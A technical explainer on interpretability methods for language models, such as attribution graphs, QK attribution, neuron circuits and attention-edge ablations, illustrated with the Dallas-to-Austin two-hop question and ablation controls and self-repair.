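An attribution graph built with frozen attention doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, which is sometimes the most important part of the explanation. For example, Claude continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which is correct but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the correct year. A graph for the logic problem about A and B would probably omit the same information, because the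 main step in that problem is attending to the correct rule.

Kamath and colleagues address this with QK attribution, named after the query and key. Leaving out the scaling factor, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j$$

They also train sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct the residual stream itself. This lets them write the vector at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias $b$ and an error $e$:

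$$x_i = \sum_m a_m^{(i)} f_m + b + e_i$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction that stands for feature $m$. Substituting this sum for both vectors and multiplying out gives

$$S_{ij} = \sum_m\sum_n a_m^{(i)}\,a_n^{(j)}\;f_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K f_n \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term pairs one feature at the receiving position with one at the sending position. The head's matrices determine whether that pair raises or lowers the score. In the Dallas prompt, a head at "is" that attends to "Dallas" might have the following terms (the numbers are invented):

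| Feature at "is" | Feature at "Dallas" | Activations | Weight of the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a capital | Texas | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | +3.0 |
| Asks for a capital | City name | 2 and 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| End of a statement | Texas | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| End of a statement | City name | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |

The total is 3.4, and most of it comes from matching the request for a capital with Texas. With 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 feature pairs, so analysts examine the largest contributions.

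In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" searched both for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of these heads, Claude predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

A large score doesn't guarantee much attention, because the softmax compares positions. If only one other position competes and its score is 0, a position with a score of 3.4 gets 97% of the attention. If the other position's score is 8, the first position gets 1%. The full explanation can therefore depend on why the head didn't attend to another position. QK attribution produces the terms for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have to look for the important negative ones by hand.

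### Dividing an edge among the heads

An analyst has to know which heads carried an edge before asking why a head attended to a word. If two features are $L$ attention layers apart and each layer has $H$ heads, information can pass through one of the heads at each layer or stay in the residual stream, so there are $(H+1)^L$ possible routes. With 8 heads and 10 layers, there are about 3.5 billion, not counting the different token positions the information could pass through.

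Because Kamath and colleagues compare features in adjacent layers only, each edge crosses just one attention layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, called its head loading, is then

$$\text{loading}_h(s\to t) = a_s\,a_t\left(f_t^{\top}\,W_O^h W_V^h\, f_s\right)A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's, and $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the head's value and output matrices. The part in brackets measures how far the head turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3 and two heads both put half of their attention on the source. If the bracketed part is 0.4 for one head and 0.01 for the other, their loadings are 1.2 and 0.03. Equal attention, in other words, can hide very different contributions.

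Breaking the paths at each layer can make the graph less reliable. Kamath and colleagues also tried transcoder-like replacements for the attention layers, and sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs. With both, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Their preferred version puts the autoencoders on the residual stream, which keeps the errors smaller but uses the original, nonlinear MLPs. An edge that passes through an MLP is therefore only a local estimate and may not hold if the prompt changes slightly.

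To test the heads behind the Aunt Sally answer, researchers selected those with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and altered the aunt-name feature only where those heads compute their attention. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They think this is likely because later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" when they normally wouldn't. These later heads wouldn't appear in a list of loadings from an ordinary run.

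QK attribution can also show that an expected step is missing. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude answers "Yes", but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first recalls the banana's colour and then compares the two. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without any clear sign that Claude works out the sum first. An analyst who assumed that Claude must compute an answer to check it would be looking for an intermediate result that may not exist.

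### What errors, pruning and grouping do to the claim

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. An error node could contain anything, including "Texas", so a graph without a "Texas" feature doesn't prove that the model skipped the first hop. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace why Claude refused. Kamath and colleagues likewise couldn't keep tracing the features that mark a multiple-choice answer as correct.

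Reconstruction errors can hide a real step. An accurate reconstruction can also include a false one, because the transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs and may do so by a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original and the replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. This is a problem for multi-hop reasoning, where the first hop may happen many layers before the answer.

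Pruning makes the graph readable by deleting nodes that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report the following results at different pruning settings for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
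|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of that input is unaccounted for. Pruning can also remove a weak shortcut, making the model's reasoning look like a single chain. The published diagrams are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

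Grouping is necessary because many features are narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. But grouping can make a step look cleaner than it is. If someone puts a feature for Texan city names in the "Texas" supernode, the supernode mixes the input of the first hop with its result. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which stops them from adjusting the groups to fit the results but doesn't correct a wrong label.

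Mislabeling features is a practical problem, even in simple addition. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented a sum ending in 5, when it actually detected a 6 and a 9 in the final digits. They had mistaken the input of a step for its output, and the same mistake is a concern with Dallas and Texas.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found a similar mismatch. The interpretability company trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a task for which earlier researchers had identified the relevant neurons. The texts that most activated one influential feature suggested that it detected a later year. But its direct effect on the output was mainly to promote end years above 60, whatever the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 90.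 Goodfire suggests that the feature may make the right comparison only in combination with others, but a label based on its example texts alone would still have been misleading.

### Tracing neurons directly

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* avoids reconstruction error by using the model's own neurons. Earlier comparisons had mostly treated the numbers in an MLP's final output as its neurons. This study uses the activations one step earlier, before the MLP's last matrix mixes them, and finds circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, the gradient method that did well on the MIB benchmark, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on a test of subject–verb agreement. The circuit needed far more edges, about 100,000, to exceed 80% faithfulness.

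For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. The agreement with Claude is encouraging because the model and the units of analysis are different. The agreement would be more convincing if the researchers hadn't known which groups to expect when they chose the 23 neurons.

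Their best evidence comes from a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23. By rescaling it on 50 questions like the Dallas one, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The model evidently still has the state available late in the forward pass, and this neuron helps determine whether it outputs the state or the capital. This would be hard to explain if the model only went straight from Dallas to Austin. However, RelP also freezes attention, so the neuron circuit doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do.

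### Starting from the attention heads

ACC++, a method from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, takes the opposite approach and starts with attention. It needs one forward pass, with no transcoder and no corrupted prompt. Instead of learned features, it uses a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to split a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions:

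$$S_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

Each pair, $u_k$ and $v_k$, works like a channel with strength $\sigma_k$. It raises the score when the receiving position has a matching component along $u_k$ and the sending position has one along $v_k$. The procedure is:

1. Choose a head that directly affects the answer, and the two positions it connects.
2. Split the residual stream at those positions into the contributions of the token embedding and of each earlier head and MLP.
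3. Estimate how much each contribution, along each direction, affects the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the contributions in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed ones become edges in the circuit.
5. Repeat for the earlier heads that the trace has reached.

The third step uses the weight after the softmax, so it accounts for the competition between positions. The circuits are also small. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits for the John and Mary task used an average of 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for the method's predecessor.

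On the Dallas prompt in the same model, Franco and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 17 adds a signal at "is" that makes head 5 of layer 18 attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". This head then moves "Austin" to the final position, where later MLPs and a head in layer 22 reinforce it. Unlike the Claude graph, the trace identifies specific heads, but their account doesn't show where the model computes Texas. "Austin" may already have been present at "Dallas", or the head may have converted Texas into Austin while moving the information. ACC++ can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output.

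The names of the signals, which a language model writes, also call for some caution. Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if its description can be used to identify the right texts more often than chance. On the John and Mary task, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small passed this test, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The signals can still show differences that a list of heads would miss. One head in GPT-2 Small copies the right name in both versions of the John and Mary task. It relies on a signal for the second item in a pair when that name comes second, and on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. Finding the same head in two circuits therefore doesn't mean that the same reasoning led to its output.

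### Automating the annotation

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping by measuring what each neuron does. They record how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Neurons go in the same group only if they are similar on both counts, and language models then write the labels. On the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, setting most groups to zero changed little, but a few had clear effects:

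| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| None (normal run) | Austin 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" set to zero | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "Capital city first token" set to zero | Texas 93.4% |
| "Not southern capitals" set to zero | Austin 98.4% |

"Oklahoma" is presumably the start of Oklahoma City, another state capital. The third row supports the single-neuron result, since the model again falls back on the state when it loses the request for a capital. The "Dallas Texas" group is less helpful. Judging by its label, it combines the city in the prompt with the state the model has to infer, so removing it can't show which of the two mattered. Arora and colleagues also had to choose the number of groups, in this case 64.

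*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from a few texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups, which costs about five cents for a small graph. In a test on 100 two-hop questions in Gemma-2 2B, half about states and half about countries, the method found a group for the intermediate place in 97. Two of the other three graphs contained features for that place, but GPT-5 mini missed them. In the third, no such feature survived pruning.

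The 97 cases aren't all correct answers, so a model can represent the intermediate place and still get the question wrong. The annotator, GPT-5 mini, also receives the question and the model's three most likely next tokens, and it could surely identify Dallas's state without the feature descriptions. Patel and colleagues tell it to base group names on those descriptions, but it may not always do so. Running the same method on "The mayor of Dallas is", where the model doesn't need the state, would be a useful check. If a "Texas" group appeared there just as often, finding one in the two-hop question would be weak evidence of reasoning.

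Their interventions are better evidence. Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the group's activation raised that probability, including on questions the model had got wrong. Swapping in a different intermediate concept, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California, would be a stricter test because the answer should change to a particular new one.

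On the Dallas question, the transcoder graph of Gemma-2 2B contains features for Texas, which are missing from Franco and colleagues' account of the same model. The two results are compatible if MLPs compute the state, since ACC++ doesn't trace the inputs to MLPs. One could test this by changing the "Texas" features and checking whether head 5 of layer 18 then delivers a different capital.

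## Cutting attention edges to test whether a step is necessary

In their account of the Dallas prompt, Franco and colleagues point to one head in Gemma-2 2B, head 5 of layer 18, that moves "Austin" from "Dallas" to the final "is". An experimenter can check a claim this specific by cutting the edge:

1. Name the edge and the step. Here the edge runs from "Dallas" to "is" in that head, and suppose the claim is that it delivers the result of the first hop, Texas.
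2. Predict what should fail and what should survive. The model should lose its preference for Austin over other state capitals. It should still name some capital, and it should still complete "The river that runs through Dallas is", which doesn't require the state.
3. Cut the edge on both questions and let the rest of the model run normally.
4. Measure the change in the logit difference.
5. Repeat with control edges that the claim says shouldn't matter.

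The test is too easy to pass unless the experimenter also predicts what the cut will leave intact, because a cut that disrupts the whole forward pass also stops the model from answering "Austin."

The cut is easy to implement incorrectly. GPT-2 Small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Removing a head requires zeroing its part of the vector before that multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed the same positions after the multiplication, when every number already mixed all 12 heads. The scores from the incorrect and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.06, and their five most important heads did not overlap.

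Accuracy can also fail to show the effect of a correct cut, especially when the model gets nearly everything right or wrong. GPT-2 Small scored 0% on Huang's addition problems and 99.5% on a copying task, but the log-probability of the right answer could still change on both.

### Masking before the softmax or zeroing after it

Suppose an attention head at "is" gives weights of 0.6 to "Dallas", 0.3 to "capital" and 0.1 to "state". Masking, the method used in attention knockout, blocks "Dallas" before the softmax, so the other two weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25. Zeroing the "Dallas" weight after the softmax leaves the other two at 0.3 and 0.1, so the weights sum to 0.4 instead of 1.

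Let $m$ be the total weight on the blocked positions, and let $\bar v_b$ and $\bar v_k$ be the weighted averages of the blocked and kept value vectors. Leaving out the output matrix, the head's output is

$$\text{intact: } m\bar v_b + (1-m)\bar v_k, \qquad \text{masked: } \bar v_k, \qquad \text{zeroed: } (1-m)\bar v_k$$

Masking therefore removes $m(\bar v_b - \bar v_k)$, the part of the blocked information that differs from the rest, while zeroing removes all of $m\bar v_b$. The table compares the two using invented values.

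| Push towards Austin per unit of attention ("Dallas", "capital", "state") | Intact | Masked | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

In the second row, "Dallas" supplies nothing that the other words don't, so masking it correctly shows no effect. Zeroing shows a loss of 1.2 because it shrinks the head's whole output. But masking also multiplies the head's attention weight on "capital" by two and a half. If "Dallas" had held 0.99 of the attention, the remaining weights would have grown a hundredfold.

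Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate the effect of masking from gradients, which saves them from masking every head in turn. Their models caption images, and they block attention to parts of the image. For a set $R$ of blocked positions, the estimated fall in a word's logit is

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R} A_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight, $G_j$ is the slope of the logit with respect to that weight, and $\bar G$ is the attention-weighted average slope. Subtracting $\bar G$ and dividing by the remaining weight account for the redistribution. In the first row of the table, this gives 0.6 × (5 − 3.8) / 0.4 = 1.8, which matches the fall from 3.8 to 2.0.

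Masking attention to a token and zeroing its value vector can give very different results. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot-controlling transformer whose first input token attracts a great deal of attention. Masking that token changed the planned actions by a median of 0.036, while zeroing its value vector changed them by 0.238. Replacing the value vector with the same token's vector from a different scene changed them by only 0.003. The model evidently relies on a nearly constant vector that contains almost no information about the scene. Zeroing alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the token carries important information.

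### What to put in place of the missing part

An experimenter can instead keep the attention weights fixed and replace the value vector that the edge carries. The same four replacements also work for whole heads and MLPs.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | How it can disturb the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the part writes, including what it writes on every prompt | Later layers may never have received a zero there |
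| Mean | The average over many prompts | Whatever is specific to this prompt | The average of several normal vectors may not be a normal vector |
| Resample | The value from a random other prompt | Whatever is specific to this prompt | The value is normal but may contradict the rest of the prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | Whatever is specific to this prompt | Less than the others, but the constant is fitted to the task |

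In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish between deletion, where a replacement removes information about the prompt, and spoofing, where it inserts something misleading. Suppose a component writes 10 in some direction for Texan cities and 12 for Californian ones. If the original prompt is about a Texan city, resampling from an Oakland prompt removes the information that the city is in Texas, but also inserts the information that it is in California. Zero ablation writes 0, which later layers have never received from this component and may handle badly.

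Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. It uses the fixed replacement with the lowest expected loss, so zero and mean ablation, which also use fixed replacements, can't give a lower one. Neither can resampling, because its expected loss is an average over many fixed replacements. All these methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the optimal amount to spoofing. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, the effect of optimal ablation for the median component was 11% of the zero-ablation effect, 33% of the mean-ablation effect and 18% of the resampling effect. Most of the zero-ablation effect was therefore due to spoofing.

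Zeroing components, the aggressive choice, also affects the circuits researchers find. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining good performance required keeping more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with averages.

A low optimal effect doesn't prove that a part is unimportant, though. Mueller and colleagues fit the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it for up to 1,000 training steps on the task's own examples. If the answer to every example is a state capital, the constant can encode "a state capital", so the ablation leaves that contribution in place. The mean has the same problem. For a specific step, a value from a matched prompt such as the Oakland one is usually the better choice, because the experimenter knows what it changes. In Li and Janson's test,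 matched prompts also ranked components similarly to optimal ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Their rank correlation with zero ablation was 0.59.

### One layer or a window of layers

Cutting an edge in one layer may have no effect because heads in neighbouring layers move the same information. Researchers therefore often block a window of several layers at once; Biran and colleagues used seven. In LLaMA 2 7B, a seven-layer window cuts 224 edges, one per head, so a positive result shows that the model needs information carried by these edges but not which of them carry it.

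*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tried windows of 1 to 11 layers on models that recognise speakers from audio and video. Windows of one or three layers produced small, noisy effects. With 11 layers, the effect spread too widely to show where the route stopped mattering, so the study used seven. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found the same trade-off in Mamba, an architecture without attention. It recommends smaller windows for smaller models, since nine layers can be 37.5% of the network.

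The choice of window size doesn't always matter. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) repeated its knockouts with several window sizes and reached the same conclusions each time. But *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which used five-layer windows, warns that its effects depend on the window and the prompt. Reporting results for two or three window sizes would let readers judge whether the choice matters.

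An attention cut can also be made at too late a layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied how certain trigger tokens make a model change language. Blocking attention to the trigger only in the late layers had no effect, because the model had already copied the information into the residual stream at the final position by layer 17.

### When the answer has two routes

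If two routes lead to the answer, the model might need both, as when it combines Texas with the request for a capital. Or either might be enough, as when a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives the same answer as the two-step route.

| Route A | Route B | Answer if both are needed (AND) | Answer if either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Right | Right |
| Cut | Works | Wrong | Right |
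| Works | Cut | Wrong | Right |
| Cut | Cut | Wrong | Wrong |

Removing one part at a time from a clean run finds both routes when the answer needs both (an AND), but neither when either is enough (an OR), because the remaining route still produces the answer. Restoring one part at a time in a corrupted run finds both routes of an OR but neither route of an AND.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe removing a component as a test of whether it is necessary, and restoring it as a test of whether it is sufficient. They stress that neither result implies the other. In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output in a corrupted run brings back "Prize", because that output already reflects everything computed before it. Removing the head breaks the answer, but restoring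 only the head's output doesn't bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. A late component can be sufficient even when the answer depends on the earlier steps that feed it.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two tests to sort edges. It labels an edge as part of an AND if only removal finds it, as part of an OR if only restoration finds it, and as additive if both do. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, removing two AND edges into the same component did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two additive edges did clearly more than removing one. The result for single OR edges is partly built in, because the method selects those edges for their lack of a removal effect. The more useful finding is that OR edges almost always came from components to which earlier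 work had assigned the same function, while AND edges usually came from components with different functions.

The direct way to find an OR relationship is to cut edges in pairs and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. If cutting A or B alone has no effect but cutting both causes a 6-logit drop, the routes are redundant. If cutting either one causes a 6-logit drop and cutting both causes the same drop, both edges are necessary. With 1,000 candidate edges there are 499,500 pairs, so in practice researchers have to choose which to test. An edge can also look unnecessary even if no second route was active in the normal run, because later components may compensate for the cut.

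### A routing graph from one forward pass

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, offer a cheap way to choose which attention edges to cut. They run the model once and score every edge by its attention weight times the length of the value vector at the sending position:

$$s = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

An edge with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 4 scores 2.0, while one with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 1 scores 0.9. The method excludes attention to the first token and from a token to itself. Starting at the answer position, it keeps the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, moves to the positions they come from, and repeats for four hops.

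They then mask all the chosen edges at once, let the remaining attention weights increase so that they still sum to 1, and measure how much the score falls. As a control, they do the same with ten random sets of the same number of edges. One task is induction, which means copying a repeated pattern. For example, after "The cat sat. The cat", the next word should be "sat". They score induction by the logit of the correct word and the other task, John and Mary, by the logit difference. The table gives averages over 100 prompts.

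| Task | Model | Edges cut | Drop, chosen edges | Drop, random edges | Prompts where random edges did as much damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| John and Mary | GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| John and Mary | GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
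| John and Mary | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The average gap is clear in all six cases. For induction in GPT-2 Small, its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.95 to 4.72. Finding the edges takes one forward pass, while patching every head in GPT-2 Small one at a time takes 145. The results held when Manvi and Tajreen reworded the prompts. The method was unreliable when it kept only 5 edges per position and worked with 10 or more. It failed when it used only the late layers.

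The chosen edges aren't a complete circuit. On induction in GPT-2 Small, they nearly always included three heads known to take part, but only sometimes included the known later heads. The score also ignores the direction of the value vector, so an edge can rank highly even if later layers don't use what it carries. On some prompts, the search followed a distracting word.

Neither task is multi-step reasoning in the sense of the Dallas problem, which has an unstated intermediate result (Texas). In both tasks, the answer is a word already in the prompt. The study shows that a quick search can find edges the model needs, but not that it can find the edge that carries a reasoning step.

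### Controls that remove as much attention

The comparison with random edges is also less fair than it looks. In a ten-token prompt, one head has 55 edges, and their weights add up to 10, so the average weight is only 0.18. The method tends to select edges with high weights. If the chosen edges average 0.9, cutting them removes five times as much attention as cutting the same number of random ones. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this accounts for part of the gap but haven't measured how much.

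A fair control would match each chosen edge with one that has a different source word but the same layer and receiving position, and a similar weight and value length. The receiving position matters because the chosen edges all lie on a path to the answer, whereas many random edges end at positions that contribute little to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its control, which removed a random set of directions of the same size as the set under study. The model may hardly use random directions.

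Matching on attention doesn't always shrink the effect. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) chose sets of 100 heads in a model that answers questions about images, then stopped those heads from attending to the image. Doing this to the two most important sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the image was relevant than when it was unrelated, while doing it to random sets from the same layers had almost no effect. Matching the random sets on how much attention they paid to the image removed none of this difference. It isn't yet known whether the routing-graph result would also hold after the same matching.

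Kadir and Sonntag also show why one random set isn't enough. When they steered heads towards part of the image instead of masking them, single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84. With $R$ random sets, of which $b$ do at least as well as the chosen one, the chance of a result this good is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

Ten sets can't bring this below 0.09, while 250 can bring it down to 0.004.

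A cut can hurt a task more than every random control does and still cause general damage. Huang chose the five most important heads for copying on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing them cut the typical probability of the right word by about a third, far more than removing random heads from the same layers. But it also hurt the model on arithmetic. In a larger run, random sets matched or exceeded the extra damage to copying 27% of the time. These heads are necessary for copying, but there is little evidence that their role is specific to it.

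### From a necessary edge to a necessary step

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ablation supports a claim about how one kind of edit changes one measure on the tested prompts, but doesn't identify a unique mechanism. If cutting the edge from "Dallas" to "is" stops the model from answering "Austin", the edge carried something the model needed to produce that answer, which could be the city, the state or the finished answer.

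Replacing the value vector on the edge can distinguish these. In each row below, the vector at "Dallas" or "Oakland" from a different prompt replaces the one in the original prompt. The other columns show the expected answer if the model has no other route for the same information.

| Prompt that supplies the vector | If the edge carries the city | If it carries the state | If it carries the finished answer |
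|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Oakland is | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| The capital of the country containing Dallas is | Austin | Washington | Washington |
| The abbreviation of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | Austin | TX |

The country and abbreviation prompts together can separate the three explanations, which the Oakland prompt can't do. Only an edge that carries the result of the first hop should produce Washington with the country prompt and Austin with the abbreviation prompt. A mixed result would suggest that the edge carries more than one of these things or that another route supplies the original information.

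If none of the replacements changes the answer, the intervention may be too weak. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* checked for this before interpreting its swaps of countries and capitals. It replaced the model's whole internal state and confirmed that this produced every target answer.

Single-step questions provide separate evidence. An edge that carries Texas should also matter for "The state containing Dallas is", but not for the question about the river. If cutting it damages all three, it probably carries the city or something even more general. The comparison should use logits rather than accuracy, because the model can still answer an easy single-step question correctly after the cut has weakened its preference for the right answer.

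*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* comes close to this ideal because it compares the effects of knockouts on two-hop questions and single facts in its eight-layer model. Equivalent evidence is often missing for large models. For example, the final ablation in *Bridge Routing Heads* covered only two-hop questions.

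## Backup routes and self-repair after an ablation

If cutting the edge from "Dallas" to "is" barely changes the answer, the edge might contribute little, or it might contribute a lot while later heads and MLPs make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair.

### What a head adds and what its removal costs

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two numbers. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Its ablation effect is the change in that logit when they replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and let the later layers respond. The difference is the self-repair:

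$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement has a direct effect of about zero. Without compensation, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An analyst who relied on the ablation alone would estimate the head's importance at 0.2, less than half of its direct effect in a normal run.

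Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text for many later-layer heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Some self-repair happens without any other component taking over. Before applying the output matrix, the model divides the final vector by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up:

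$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if the correct logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head's direct effect leaves 9.5, which rescaling raises to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against treating this figure as precise. They suggest freezing the normalisation factor during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the vector's length the most.

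Their measure works only for heads that write towards the final answer. If a head delivers "Texas" and a later MLP turns it into "Austin", the head's direct effect on "Austin" may be close to zero even if the answer depends heavily on it. Here, a probe for "Texas" at the final position could be used instead of the logit. If the probe's score drops just after the ablation and recovers a few layers later, another component has probably restored the intermediate result.

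### Backup name movers and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the final position. When the researchers removed them, other heads contributed more to the right name, and eight of these are now called backup name movers. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this.

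McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of a whole attention layer on factual prompts, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

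A pair of toy functions from the same study shows how differently the two responses work. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and the ablation sets $x$ to zero.

| Toy model | $f$ in a normal run | $f$ after the ablation | $y$ before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $f = -x$ | $-u$ | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: $f = u$ only when $x$ is missing | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged because a backup takes over its job, or because a later component had been erasing its contribution, in which case nothing replaces it. Partial erasure can also look like self-repair. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The measured self-repair is $0.7x$, although nothing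 has taken over the early component's job.

### Removing the primary heads first

A backup that does little in a normal run will score badly in a search that ablates one head at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore look for heads that matter more once the primary heads are gone:

1. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure how far the model's output moves.
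2. Ablate all the primary heads together and take the result as a new baseline.
3. Ablate each candidate again, this time with the primary heads already missing.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

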